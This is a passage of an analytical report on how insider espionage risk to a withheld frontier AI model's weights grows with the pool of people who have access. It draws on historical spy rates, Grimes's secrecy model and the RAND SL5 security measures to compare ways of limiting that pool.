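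In the invented example, the pool grows from 250 people to 740 in four years. If one person in a hundred would always accept, there is a 92 per cent chance that the original 250 include at least one such person, and growth raises this only slightly, to 99.9 per cent. If only one in 10,000 would accept, growth almost triples the chance, from 2.5 to 7.1 per cent. Growth therefore raises the chance proportionally more when willing people are rare. Even after finding a willing person, an intelligence service would still have much to do to steal the weights.

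At eleven approaches a day, the rate implied by MI5's two totals, a service could message all 740 people in the pool in less than ten weeks. Identifying them would be harder, because a cooling engineer, for example, may not advertise which building they work in. A LinkedIn message is also a much weaker approach than months of friendship. But a large service could probably make at least a first attempt on everyone it can name. After that, it could wait for new people to join the pool, about 120 a year in the example, or for somebody's circumstances to change.

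### Debt, dismissal and other changes of mind

People who refuse an approach one year may accept one in a later year, after running into debt, divorcing, missing a promotion or losing their job. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are willing at the start, and that each year one in 500 of the others becomes willing. If a service approaches the same hundred people once a year, its chance of having found someone rises from 63 per cent in the first year to 80 per cent by the fourth. Four rounds in a single month would leave it at about 63 per cent. Repetition helps here because people's circumstances change between attempts, so a patient service benefits more from a long hold than from a short one.

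Some of these changes are predictable. Prosecutors say Alfozan answered that he would not leave until his stock vested, so his refusal applied only until then. His answer concerned a job, but a recruiter for an intelligence service could use the same date. A cancelled release could change several people's minds at once. So could a round of dismissals, which is why the American warnings of 2025 focused so heavily on former employees. Vetting at hiring will miss these changes. Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that checking someone's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop over time.

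Changes in an insider's circumstances can also work in the developer's favour. Somebody who was desperate for money in their first year may be rich after a share sale. If people become willing to cooperate and later change their minds, the number who are willing on any given day can stay the same while the number who have ever been willing keeps rising. A service benefits from that rise only if it contacts people while they are willing.

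### Choosing better targets

The models so far assume that the service picks people at random, but services assess people first to find those more likely to accept. If a service can choose a hundred people who each have a 3 per cent chance of accepting, rather than the average 1 per cent, the chance that at least one accepts rises from 63 to 95 per cent. A larger pool makes this selection easier because it is likely to contain more people with obvious debts or grievances.

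Services can also learn from each approach. An early recruit may know which colleagues gamble, who has quarrelled with a manager and who is about to leave, and this information improves the next approach. Even a refusal can be useful, as in the story of the diplomat. The risk from repeated approaches could therefore grow faster than the simple formula suggests.

But better selection also makes the size of the pool matter less. If a service can recognise the three most promising people in a pool of 250, it gains less when another 490 join than a service that chooses blindly. The newcomers help it mainly if one of them is more promising than anyone it has already found.

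### What happens when people report an approach?

A person who refuses may also tell the company or the police. In November 2025 the British government said MI5 had identified two LinkedIn profiles, under the names Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen, that were being used on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Simon Whelband, a researcher for the Conservative MP Neil O'Brien, said he had received a job offer in poor English from one of them. Chatbots can now correct such messages, so poor English is no longer a dependable warning sign.

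Reporting can put a ceiling on accumulation. Suppose a service approaches one new person after another, each of whom accepts with probability *p*. Those who refuse report the approach with probability *r*, and the first report ends the campaign. The chance that the service succeeds before anyone reports it, however many people it is prepared to approach, is:

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

With *p* at 1 per cent, the service will eventually succeed if nobody reports an approach. If one refuser in a hundred reports, its chance of success falls to 50 per cent. If one in ten reports, the chance falls to 9 per cent, and the campaign lasts about nine approaches on average. Under these assumptions, a developer could gain more by persuading a tenth of its people to report than by halving the size of the pool.

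Reporting one approach will rarely end a whole campaign. The report may expose a single fake profile while the service continues with others, in which case the ceiling is higher. People also have to recognise an approach before they can report it, and a spy's message looks much like an ordinary headhunter's. Someone who has already written three paid papers for a spy may realise this too late and be afraid of losing their job, so a developer that wants to hear from such people has to make it safe for them to come forward.

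Former insiders are probably less likely to report an approach. They no longer attend the training sessions, they may not know whom to call, and those who left on bad terms have little reason to help. If only one in fifty reports an approach, the service's chance of succeeding before anyone reports is 34 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if one in ten does. A service may therefore find it easier to get each useful fact from former insiders than from current ones, because it can keep trying for longer without the developer finding out.

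The people around a withheld model also end up scattered among several companies. If a former Anthropic engineer who now works at OpenAI reports a strange approach, OpenAI's security team will hear about it first, although the recruiter may have been after Anthropic's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing across AI companies, industry and government as the second most important improvement to AI security. The paper's agenda also includes vetting staff for access to sensitive AI capabilities and giving developers classified intelligence about threats. The paper discloses that several contributors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from some of the recommendations, but sharing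 reports of approaches would be useful regardless.

### Volunteers need no approach

Some insiders contact a foreign service on their own initiative. Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, telephoned the Soviet embassy. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, had to approach CIA officers in Moscow several times, starting in January 1977. The agency feared a KGB trap and took more than a year to respond.

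Katherine Herbig, who studied American espionage cases for the US Defense Department, found that most of the spies had volunteered. Known cases may overstate the share of volunteers, because volunteers often leave traces when they make contact, as Pelton did, while a carefully recruited spy might never appear in the records. Still, volunteers are common enough that counting approaches measures only part of the risk.

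A developer cannot stop volunteers by teaching its staff to report suspicious strangers, because an insider may decide to sell before any stranger is involved. The number of volunteers depends on how many people have something to offer, for how long, and how many of them become desperate or angry in that time, so the natural unit is the person-year. In the invented example, current insiders account for 1,000 person-years over four years and former insiders for 980. If one person in 10,000 volunteered each year, an illustrative rate, the chance of at least one volunteer would be 9.5 per cent among current insiders and 18 per cent with former insiders included. Some volunteers would have little left to sell. If knowledge has a half-life of one year, the former insiders' 980 person-years are equivalent to about 470 with fresh knowledge.

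People who answer fake job advertisements fall between recruits and volunteers, because the intelligence service makes the first approach but the applicant chooses to respond. A former custodian who would never telephone an embassy might well apply for a consulting job, and the service can leave the advertisement online for as long as the model is withheld.

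## What do earlier long-held secrets say about how often insiders betray them?

The rate of one volunteer per 10,000 person-years in the last calculation was only an illustration. Rates from historical cases differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If the people in the invented example spied as rarely as Americans with security clearances have since 1947, the chance that anyone in the pool would spy during a four-year hold would be about 0.1 per cent. The chance would be about 86 per cent at the rate seen among the staff of wartime Los Alamos.

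### American spies since 1947

The US Defense Department founded PERSEREC, a research centre on personnel security, after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a navy radioman who had spied for about twenty years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the centre's database to describe 209 Americans who committed espionage or a related offence. Of these, 186 committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, meaning they passed or tried to pass controlled security information to a foreign government. The others include people who leaked secrets to the press or exported restricted technology. The database also covers spies who defected or died before trial.

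When they began, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Turning the 138 into a rate requires the number of Americans who held clearances over the same period, and for most of it nobody counted them properly. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, put the number at about 4.3 million in March 1985, excluding CIA and NSA staff (GAO 1985). GAO's *Information and Personnel Security* gave estimates of 3.7 million for the end of that year and 3.2 million for the end of 1987. The total was about 3.2 million in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It had risen to 4.9 million by October 2012, when the government had produced only three official tallies (FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*). FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reported a peak of 5.1 million in 2013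 and a fall to 4.2 million in 2015.

An average of 3.5 million from 1947 to 2015 is therefore a reasonable guess, although the early decades are very uncertain. Over 69 years it makes about 240 million person-years, and the rate is:

138 / 240 million ≈ 0.57 spies per million person-years

That is one known spy for every 1.75 million person-years. The pool in the invented example grows from 250 people to 740 and accumulates 1,980 person-years in four years. At that rate, the expected number of spies in the pool is 0.0011, a chance of about one in 900 that it contains any. If the average number of clearances was only 2 million, the chance rises to about one in 500.

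People with Top Secret clearances are a better comparison, because most clearance-holders never handle anything that a foreign service would pay much for. They made up about 32 per cent of all clearance-holders in 2015, but 95 of the 138 spies, or 69 per cent, held a Top Secret clearance. If that 2015 share is typical of the whole period, people with Top Secret clearances were nearly five times as likely as other clearance-holders to become known spies. Their rate was about one per 800,000 person-years, which would give the invented pool a 0.24 per cent chance of containing a spy.

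By the same rough method, clearance-holders began spying about three times as often in the 1980s as they did from 1990 to 2015. Herbig attributes the surge partly to young servicemen who wanted money and were often bad at spying. The later decline may be smaller than it appears, because she counts spies by the year they began, and investigators may not yet have found everyone who began recently.

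Herbig could determine how 207 of the 209 spies started. Of these, 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. The earlier models of repeated approaches describe direct recruitment by a service, which accounts for only a little over a quarter of known American spies.

### How many spies were former insiders?

Herbig's figures also allow a rough comparison between current and former insiders. Of the 186 people who committed classic espionage, 134 held clearances when they began and only ten relied on past clearances. Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, and Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee, were among those who sold what they remembered.

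If there had been as many former clearance-holders as current ones, the former holders' rate would have been about one-thirteenth of the current holders'. The true ratio may be lower, because people often leave cleared jobs in mid-life and live for decades afterwards. In the invented example, former insiders account for 980 of the 1,980 person-years. At one-thirteenth of the risk, those 980 are equivalent to about 75 person-years of current access, so they would raise the chance of a betrayal by about 7 or 8 per cent of its original value, whereas counting all person-years equally would nearly double it.

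This is probably the best available evidence against the idea that a growing pool of former insiders greatly increases the danger, but it isn't conclusive. Employers monitor current staff much more closely than former staff, so former insiders who spy may be less likely to be detected. And a serving officer who starts spying and continues after retirement counts only as a current insider.

Some former insiders have also had valuable secrets to sell. Robert Hoffman left the US Navy in 2011 after twenty years, during which he worked with the electronic sensors submarines use for surveillance. The next year an FBI agent posing as a Russian wrote to him, and Hoffman agreed within hours to help. He wrote down secrets from memory, saved them on memory sticks and left them in a hollow tree. The secrets could have helped Russia track American submarines if real Russian officers had received them.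 Harold Nicholson, a former CIA officer, had been in prison for about ten years when he began using his son Nathan to pass messages to Russian intelligence in 2006. The Russians paid $47,000, largely because they still wanted to know how the Americans had caught him.

Other spies were never insiders themselves. Of the 62 people without clearances, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, transcribed notes that her husband brought home from the State Department, and the couple spied for Cuba for thirty years. A developer's count of everyone who has ever had access to a model would leave out people like her.

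### Four spies at Los Alamos

Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who came with the British mission. Theodore Hall was an American physicist who offered his services to the Soviets in late 1944, while still in his teens. David Greenglass was an army machinist. Oscar Seborer, an engineer whose Soviet code name was Godsend, worked at the laboratory from 1944 to 1946.

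The laboratory opened in spring 1943 and had a few thousand workers by the summer of 1945. If its scientific and technical staff rose steadily from almost nobody to 2,000 over 29 months, they accumulated about 2,400 person-years. If one includes guards, maintenance crews and other workers, and the total rose to 5,000, the figure is about 6,000. Taking 4,000 as a middle estimate, the rate is:

4 / 4,000 = 1 spy per 1,000 person-years

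At that rate, the invented pool would contain an average of 1.98 spies over four years, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−1.98), or about 86 per cent. That chance is 96 per cent with the smaller estimate of person-years and 73 per cent with the larger one. Four cases are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if the person-years were exact, four spies could plausibly have come from a true rate anywhere between about a quarter of this one and two and a half times it.

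Person-years may be the wrong denominator. According to *Spies*, an older online account of espionage at the laboratory, Fuchs was already spying for the Soviet Union in Britain before he went to Los Alamos, where he gained more to betray. If such people bring the risk with them, the number of arrivals matters more than how long they stay. If 5,000 people passed through the site during the war, the four spies among them were one in 1,250. At that rate, a pool of 740 would have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one spy.

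Identifying the four known spies took more than seventy years. The public knew only about Fuchs and Greenglass until 1995, according to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019). That year the US government released decrypted Soviet cables that exposed Hall, and Klehr and Haynes identified Seborer in 2019. A rate calculated in 1994 would therefore have been half the present figure. An informant had led the FBI to Seborer in 1955, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but he had already moved to the Soviet Union and the case stayed in classified files.

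The number of spies also doesn't indicate how much they gave away. The laboratory considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of the four. He worked on the implosion method that set off the plutonium bomb, and he gave his courier sketches of the weapon. Even if Hall, Greenglass and Seborer had been loyal, the Soviet Union would have had much of what it needed.

### Bletchley Park and John Cairncross

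Some large groups have kept secrets from the public for decades. Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke German ciphers in the Second World War, had about 9,000 staff at its peak. Most went home in 1945 and did not tell even their families what they had done. French and Polish authors later revealed parts of the story, but it became widely known in Britain only in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published a book about it.

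Moscow, however, had known during the war. John Cairncross, a British civil servant who had been working for Soviet intelligence since the 1930s, joined Bletchley Park in 1942. He smuggled out decrypted German messages, including some that helped the Soviet Union prepare for the battle of Kursk in 1943. He confessed to MI5 in 1964, but the public did not learn that he had been a Soviet spy until 1979. The staff's long silence is therefore very little evidence of whether a foreign government had the secret.

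The Americans had a similar experience with Venona, the project that decrypted the Soviet cables. It stayed secret from the public until 1995, but by the end of the 1940s, William Weisband, a linguist who worked with the American codebreakers, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, had both told the Soviets about it.

Bletchley Park provides a third rate. If its staff rose steadily from about 200 to 9,000 during the war in Europe, they accumulated roughly 25,000 person-years. Cairncross is the only known spy on the staff, so the rate is one spy per 25,000 person-years. At that rate, the invented pool would have about an 8 per cent chance of a betrayal. A single case is a very weak basis for a rate, and other staff may have spied undetected.

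### Why the rates differ so much

| Group | Known spies | Estimated person-years | Chance of at least one spy in the invented pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with any clearance, 1947–2015 | 138 | 240 million | 0.1% |
| Americans with Top Secret clearances, 1947–2015 | 95 | 77 million | 0.2% |
| Bletchley Park, 1939–1945 | 1 | 25,000 | 8% |
| Los Alamos, 1943–1945 | 4 | 4,000 | 86% |

The Los Alamos rate is about 1,750 times the rate for all Americans with clearances, partly because the Soviet Union badly wanted the bomb and much of what it needed was in one laboratory. Most of the millions of clearance-holders were soldiers, clerks and contractors whose secrets a foreign government could do without. The higher rate among people with Top Secret clearances also suggests that more valuable access attracts more spying, though that difference is only a factor of five.

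Ideology probably explains much of the rest. All four Los Alamos spies were communists or sympathised with communism, at a time when many educated people did and the Soviet Union was an American ally. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. In Herbig's data, by contrast, money was the sole or main motive for 102 of the 209, and loyalty to another country or cause was for 52. But among those who began after 1990, the two motives were almost equally common.

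The Manhattan Project was also in a hurry to find physicists and machinists. The Americans largely relied on British assurances about Fuchs, whose communist past the British authorities knew about. The project censored mail and restricted travel, but that did not stop people who were already committed to helping the Soviets. Later clearance-holders had to pass a background investigation and sign a legally binding secrecy agreement.

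Undetected spies could account for some of the difference, but surely not most of it. Historians have studied Los Alamos for decades using decrypted cables and Soviet records, and they have no comparable evidence about American clearance-holders in 2010. If investigators had found only one in ten of the spies with clearances, the true rate would be ten times higher, and the Los Alamos rate would still be 175 times as high as that. Nobody can estimate the number of undiscovered betrayals, but it would have to be enormous to close the gap.

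People discuss Los Alamos because spies gave away its secrets, so its betrayal rate is bound to be higher than that of a randomly chosen secret project. Bletchley Park guarded something comparably valuable and recruited from the same generation, but its known betrayal rate was much lower.

A frontier AI company resembles Los Alamos in that it has a small number of highly valuable secrets, hires quickly and internationally, and employs some people with strong views about who should control the technology. It lacks a government's powers to vet people, and its employees live in ordinary cities rather than on a fenced site. But communism in the 1940s gave the Soviet Union many scientists willing to help it, and no foreign government seems to have comparable appeal among AI researchers today. In that respect, the company is more like the cleared population, in which money matters more as a motive.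 High pay may make its researchers harder to bribe, though perhaps not its contractors.

The four Los Alamos spies are a better guide to leaks of algorithmic insights than to theft of weights, because a scientist could reveal much of the bomb's design from memory. None of the percentages in the table is the probability that someone would steal the weights.

The people around a withheld model probably wouldn't all be as prone to spying as the staff of Los Alamos. In the invented example, the developer's own employees hold only 50 of the 250 posts and account for 200 person-years of current access over four years. If they spied at the Los Alamos rate, and the contractors and data-centre staff spied at the rate for Americans with clearances, the chance of at least one spy among current insiders would be about 18 per cent, with almost all of that risk coming from the employees. On these assumptions,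 a developer should worry much more about who fills its 50 most sensitive posts than about the contractors who make up most of the growing pool.

### Grimes's model of how secrets come out

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. Grimes (2016) hoped the theory would help to counter anti-science narratives. His formula for the chance that a secret has come out after *t* years is:

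L = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^N))

N is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is each person's chance of exposing it in a year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated, and an FBI scandal over unreliable forensic evidence. Using his lowest estimate, about four in a million, he calculated that a Moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would have a 95 per cent chance of coming out within about 3.7 years. To keep the chance of exposure below 5 per cent over 25 years, a group could have no more than about 500 members.

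Grimes also modelled groups that shrink. If a secret concerns a single past event and needs no new people, the number who know it falls as they die. He used a standard mortality curve for these groups, and exponential decline for groups whose members disappear faster. But his original equation multiplied the number of years by the risk in the latest year, as if the group had always been its present size. A shrinking group could therefore appear less likely to have exposed its secret after fifty years than after fourteen, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed.

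Suppose 10,000 people know a secret and their number halves every ten years. The original equation gives a 19 per cent chance of exposure after about fourteen years and only 6 per cent after fifty. In March 2016, Grimes (2016) acknowledged in *Correction* that the equation was valid for a group of constant size but not for one that changes. The corrected version adds up the risk from each moment:

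L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(*t*)d*t*)

Here φ(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N(*t*) is the risk at time *t*, and the integral runs from the start of the secret to the present. In the same example, this formula gives a chance of about 31 per cent after fourteen years and 43 per cent after fifty.

The error works in the opposite direction for a growing pool. In the invented example, the original equation treats all 740 people as having known the secret from the first day, and gives a 1.2 per cent chance of exposure in four years. The corrected equation gives 0.8 per cent, almost the same as multiplying *p* by the 1,980 person-years, which is how the espionage rates above work.

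The correction did not address every objection. In *Responses do not address the heart of the mathematical flaws*, an exchange on the journal's website in January 2016, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016) had criticised the equations and their originality. According to mjrobbins, only a standard probability curve remained without the faulty equations, and the input values were "completely unsupportable". RichardSJTol pointed out that survival models with changing risks had existed in statistics since 1972.

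The complaint about the input values is more serious. All three of Grimes's examples are secrets that came out. Leaving out similar secrets that were kept would make his value of *p* too high. But *p* would be too low if far fewer people knew each secret than he assumed. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire workforce of about 30,000, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 people knew, each was about a hundred times as likely to expose it as he estimated.

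Bletchley Park's secrecy is consistent with Grimes's model. If 10,000 people knew the secret for 29 years, his value of *p* gives a chance of exposure of at most 69 per cent, so the secret had at least a 31 per cent chance of lasting that long. But under the model the secret would count as kept, even though Cairncross had passed decrypted messages to Moscow. Grimes modelled public exposure, whereas a spy and his employers both want the betrayal to stay secret. The public may well know that a developer is withholding an AI model, so the risk that matters is that someone secretly helps a foreign government to get it.

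### Does the risk change with time in post?

Measuring betrayals per person-year means assuming that someone's first year in a job is as risky as their tenth. Many known spies do not fit that assumption. Fuchs and Cairncross were already working for Moscow when they arrived. Ana Montes trained with Cuban intelligence in March 1985, before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became the leading analyst on Cuba. Herbig also describes Glenn Shriver, an American graduate whom Chinese intelligence paid $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and the CIA. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before he had seen any classified documents. The risk from spies like these comes with each new hire.

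Others change after years of loyal service. Of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, 34 were at least 40 when they began spying and only 11 were under 30. Age is a poor measure of how long someone has held a job, since a 59-year-old contractor may be new, but these ages suggest that many had already had long careers. About a third of all 209 people reportedly had trouble with debt shortly before they began spying. Debts, divorces and quarrels at work can happen in any year, which fits a steady risk of betrayal better than one that disappears after the first few months.

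Departures may themselves increase the risk of betrayal. Herbig cites research which found that people often steal from or damage an organisation when they leave it, especially if it has forced them out. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, resented the terms of his early retirement in 1989 and took a cache of classified navy documents with him. He later tried to sell them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000.

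 He later tried to sell them for $100,000 to buyers who turned out to be FBI agents.

The effect of turnover on risk depends on which pattern holds. In the invented example, 740 people enter the pool over four years, compared with 250 if nobody ever left. If the risk comes with each arrival, turnover almost triples it. If it comes with each year in the job, turnover doesn't change the risk from current staff, who accumulate 1,000 person-years either way. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require knowing how long the millions of people who never spied had served, as well as the few who did.

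## Can a developer keep the pool small through a long hold?

The pool of 740 people in the invented example is based on the developer keeping 250 posts filled throughout the hold, which may not be necessary. A model that serves no customers doesn't need an internet connection, copies in several regions or engineers on call. The developer could put the weights on encrypted drives, lock the drives in a vault under a few custodians and delete every other copy. The number of people with access would fall on the first day and stay low, so a withheld model could have fewer people with access to its weights than a released one.

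RAND (2024) lends some support to this argument. At SL5, weights outside production use would sit on a completely isolated network, but RAND thought that supporting production models at that level would take more research. A stored model is therefore probably the easiest kind to protect well.

### Why developers keep using models they withhold

Developers have good reasons to let staff use a finished model while they withhold it from the public. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launch, and Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

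Those periods were short, but the incentive to use a model internally could grow. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI automates AI research, a frontier model's value will come more from work inside the company than from customers. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may hesitate to release a model that speeds up research because it would also help their competitors. A developer that withholds a model for this reason will use it as much as it can.

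Safety research also makes it harder to keep the pool small. If a developer withholds a model because it misbehaved in tests, its safety researchers will want to find out why, and some of their methods need direct access to the weights. Sealing the model stops that work, which may prolong the hold.

### Sealed and working holds in numbers

Suppose the developer in the invented example seals its model on the first day and keeps thirty of the 250 posts. Ten are for custodians, with turnover of 20 per cent a year, and twenty are for guards and technicians at the vault, with turnover of 50 per cent a year. The first thirty people come from the original 250, and the other 220 lose access. Over four years, the formula gives 10 × (1 + 0.2 × 4) = 18 current and former custodians and 20 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 60 current and former guards and technicians.

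| | Working hold | Sealed hold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with access | 250 | 30 |
| Newcomers each year | 122.5 | 12 |
| Pool after four years | 740 | 78 |
| The same, with the 220 who lost access at the start | 740 | 298 |
| Pool after eight years, with the 220 | 1,230 | 346 |

By the formula alone, the sealed pool is about a tenth the size of the working one after four years. Including the 220 raises it to two-fifths. They count because they still know the names and habits of the ten custodians, even if the old server location is useless to a thief after the move. If knowledge has a half-life of one year, then after four years the sealed hold's former insiders are equivalent to about 30 people who have just left, compared with 166 in the working hold. With a half-life of five years, the figures are 163 and 376.

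A sealed hold keeps this advantage only while nobody new gets access to the model. If the developer admits forty new researchers for a two-month study, the pool grows by more than it would in three years of ordinary turnover. If it instead chose the forty from the 220 people who already know the model, the pool would not grow.

### Fewer posts or longer tenures?

Between the two extremes, a developer can run a working hold with fewer people. RAND recommends centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems at Security Level 2, and reducing the number of people with authorised access at Level 3. Both measures cut N, the number of posts. In the example, suppose the 200 contractor and data-centre posts are spread evenly over four sites. If the developer keeps the model at only one site, 150 contractors and data-centre staff will have had access after four years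 instead of 600. The whole pool is then 290, or 440 counting the 150 people at the other three sites who lost access at the start.

Centralising copies works only if the developer finds them all. Researchers may have put one on a separate server for an experiment, and RAND warns that a thief can steal a forgotten copy however well the developer guards the main one.

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer sharply cuts the number of authorised people, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that restricted software interfaces could ease the conflict, because most researchers need to use the weights but don't need to be able to copy them.

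Longer tenures lower the turnover rate, *a*, without changing the number of posts. To encourage them, a developer might offer custodians bonuses that pay out only after several years. The table compares longer tenures with fewer posts, measuring exposure over four years in person-years. The last column counts a former insider's year as one-thirteenth of a current insider's, the rough ratio from Herbig's figures on American spies.

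| | Current insiders | Former insiders | Total, all years equal | Total, former years at one-thirteenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hold | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 | 1,075 |
| Half the turnover | 1,000 | 490 | 1,490 | 1,038 |
| Half the posts from the first day | 500 | 990 | 1,490 | 576 |
| Sealed hold | 120 | 976 | 1,096 | 195 |

If former insiders are as dangerous as current ones, halving turnover and halving the number of posts each remove a quarter of the exposure over four years. If former insiders are only one-thirteenth as dangerous, halving turnover removes less than 4 per cent and halving posts removes 46 per cent. The one-thirteenth ratio is very uncertain, but a developer doesn't need to know the true figure to see that cutting posts is at least as good as cutting turnover over that period.

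The sealed hold has almost as many former-insider years as the working hold, because 220 people become former insiders on the first day. The objection that earlier staff remember things is correct, but sealing still cuts total exposure by 45 per cent on the less favourable assumption and by 82 per cent on the other.

No outsider can check whether a developer has cut its posts, because companies don't publish the numbers. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators approximate counts of employees and contractors at each level of access, including access to the weights of retired but highly capable models. The reports would be confidential, since details of the defences could help a malicious insider.

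### Reducing what access yields

A developer can also keep people in their jobs but limit what each of them could steal. The SL5 draft places systems that work directly with the weights in weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers can still run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, so most of them would never have the chance to copy the weights.

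The enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The draft sets no figure, but the right one depends on the length of the hold. At one megabit a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days to leave, well within the four-year hold. To keep the whole file from leaking in that time, the limit would have to be about 127 kilobits a second, or lower if the thief would accept a compressed version. At 127 kilobits a second, the enclave could send roughly 4,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for eighty people who each receive fifty tokens a second but not for thousands of AI agents. A strict limit would therefore cause the most trouble for the developer that uses its withheld model most heavily. RAND's experts also disagreed about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they caused little inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and harmful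 to legitimate work.

Confidential computing protects the weights while a model runs by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, so even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Many of the 200 contractors and data-centre staff in the example, who might otherwise have access to the weights, would know only where they are. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In the later survey by Gekker and colleagues, it ranked fourth in importance among all security priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

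The technology still had gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues report that some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a separate processor in the host machine. They also describe attacks in which an insider gets data out by combining several permitted operations. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a developer that starts a hold now will have to rely largely on chips already on sale.

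### New keys, second signatures and deletion

New keys, sites and procedures make former insiders' knowledge become outdated sooner. But a new key doesn't protect copies that have already been stolen. If somebody stole the encrypted file in the first year, the first year's key will still open it in the fourth. Former custodians who held parts of an old key therefore remain dangerous for longer than the developer's current key arrangements suggest, and the developer should make sure that they have destroyed those parts.

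Very tight control of keys can lock out the developer itself. At SL5, RAND would bar any alternative way to recover a lost key. If only a few custodians hold the key over many years, illness, death or a departure on bad terms could make the lockout permanent. The developer can guard against this by dividing the key among ten people so that any three can open the vault, but then three corrupt custodians can open it too.

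Dual authorisation means that a thief must corrupt two people instead of one. Suppose each of the ten custodians in the sealed hold has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupt. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is 0.4 per cent. By the end of the fourth year, eighteen people have been custodians. At the same 1 per cent chance each, the figures rise to 16.5 and 1.4 per cent. The first risk has grown by a factor of 1.7 and the second by a factor of more than three, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people. The 1.4 per cent figure is somewhat too high, since two corrupt custodians are of little use to a thief unless they serve at the same time.

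Deletion brings the number of posts to zero. It also ends the exposure of the weights if no copy survives, but former researchers keep their algorithmic insights. The developer loses the model and the chance to study why it misbehaved. It could train a similar one later, and more cheaply if training methods keep improving, so the developer loses less by deleting later in a hold. But theft also does less damage by then. Some developers have promised not to delete models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of publicly released models, and of later models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, so a working hold there could last indefinitely.

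### The SL5 draft's rules for staff

The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public plan for vetting and controlling people around a frontier model. It gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights.

| Level | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
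| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also following dual-authorisation rules and giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone would fill in a long background questionnaire modelled on the SF-86, the form that Americans complete for a government security clearance. At the top two levels, the company would also interview applicants and their referees. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, with the interval shrinking to 13 months at SenL-5. A SenL-5 custodian who served for a four-year hold would be screened again three times. These repeat screenings would catch some of the debts and grievances that develop after hiring, but they stop when the person leaves, which is why the restrictions on former custodians matter. The draft leaves the details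 of those restrictions to a separate document.

Only people at SenL-5 could enter the most protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, would need a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company would log what they did. Critical operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.

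These rules protect the weights but require highly trusted people. Keeping two of them in a room around the clock takes 17,520 working hours a year, or about ten full-time employees. The ten custodians of the sealed hold would just about cover this. A working hold is harder to staff, because every place from which staff can reach the isolated network counts as a protected area. Each of the fifty employees in the example would need either SenL-5 clearance, the highest level, or an escort. Escorting them would take a considerable staff, and either arrangement would add to the pool.

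The SL5 draft leaves open whether any of this is enough. It describes private vetting as inherently limited and questions whether a company can make it adequate without the government's help. It also doesn't settle how to screen non-US citizens and staff at foreign offices to an equivalent standard, or whether the monitoring is feasible under strict state laws in California and Illinois. Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that doesn't commit either company to following it.

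### How far away are AI companies?

RAND wrote in a 2024 study that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo, who co-wrote that study, argued in his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States would still be years from protecting AI systems against hostile states even if national security depended on it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier companies falls short of SL5, and companies on their present path will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

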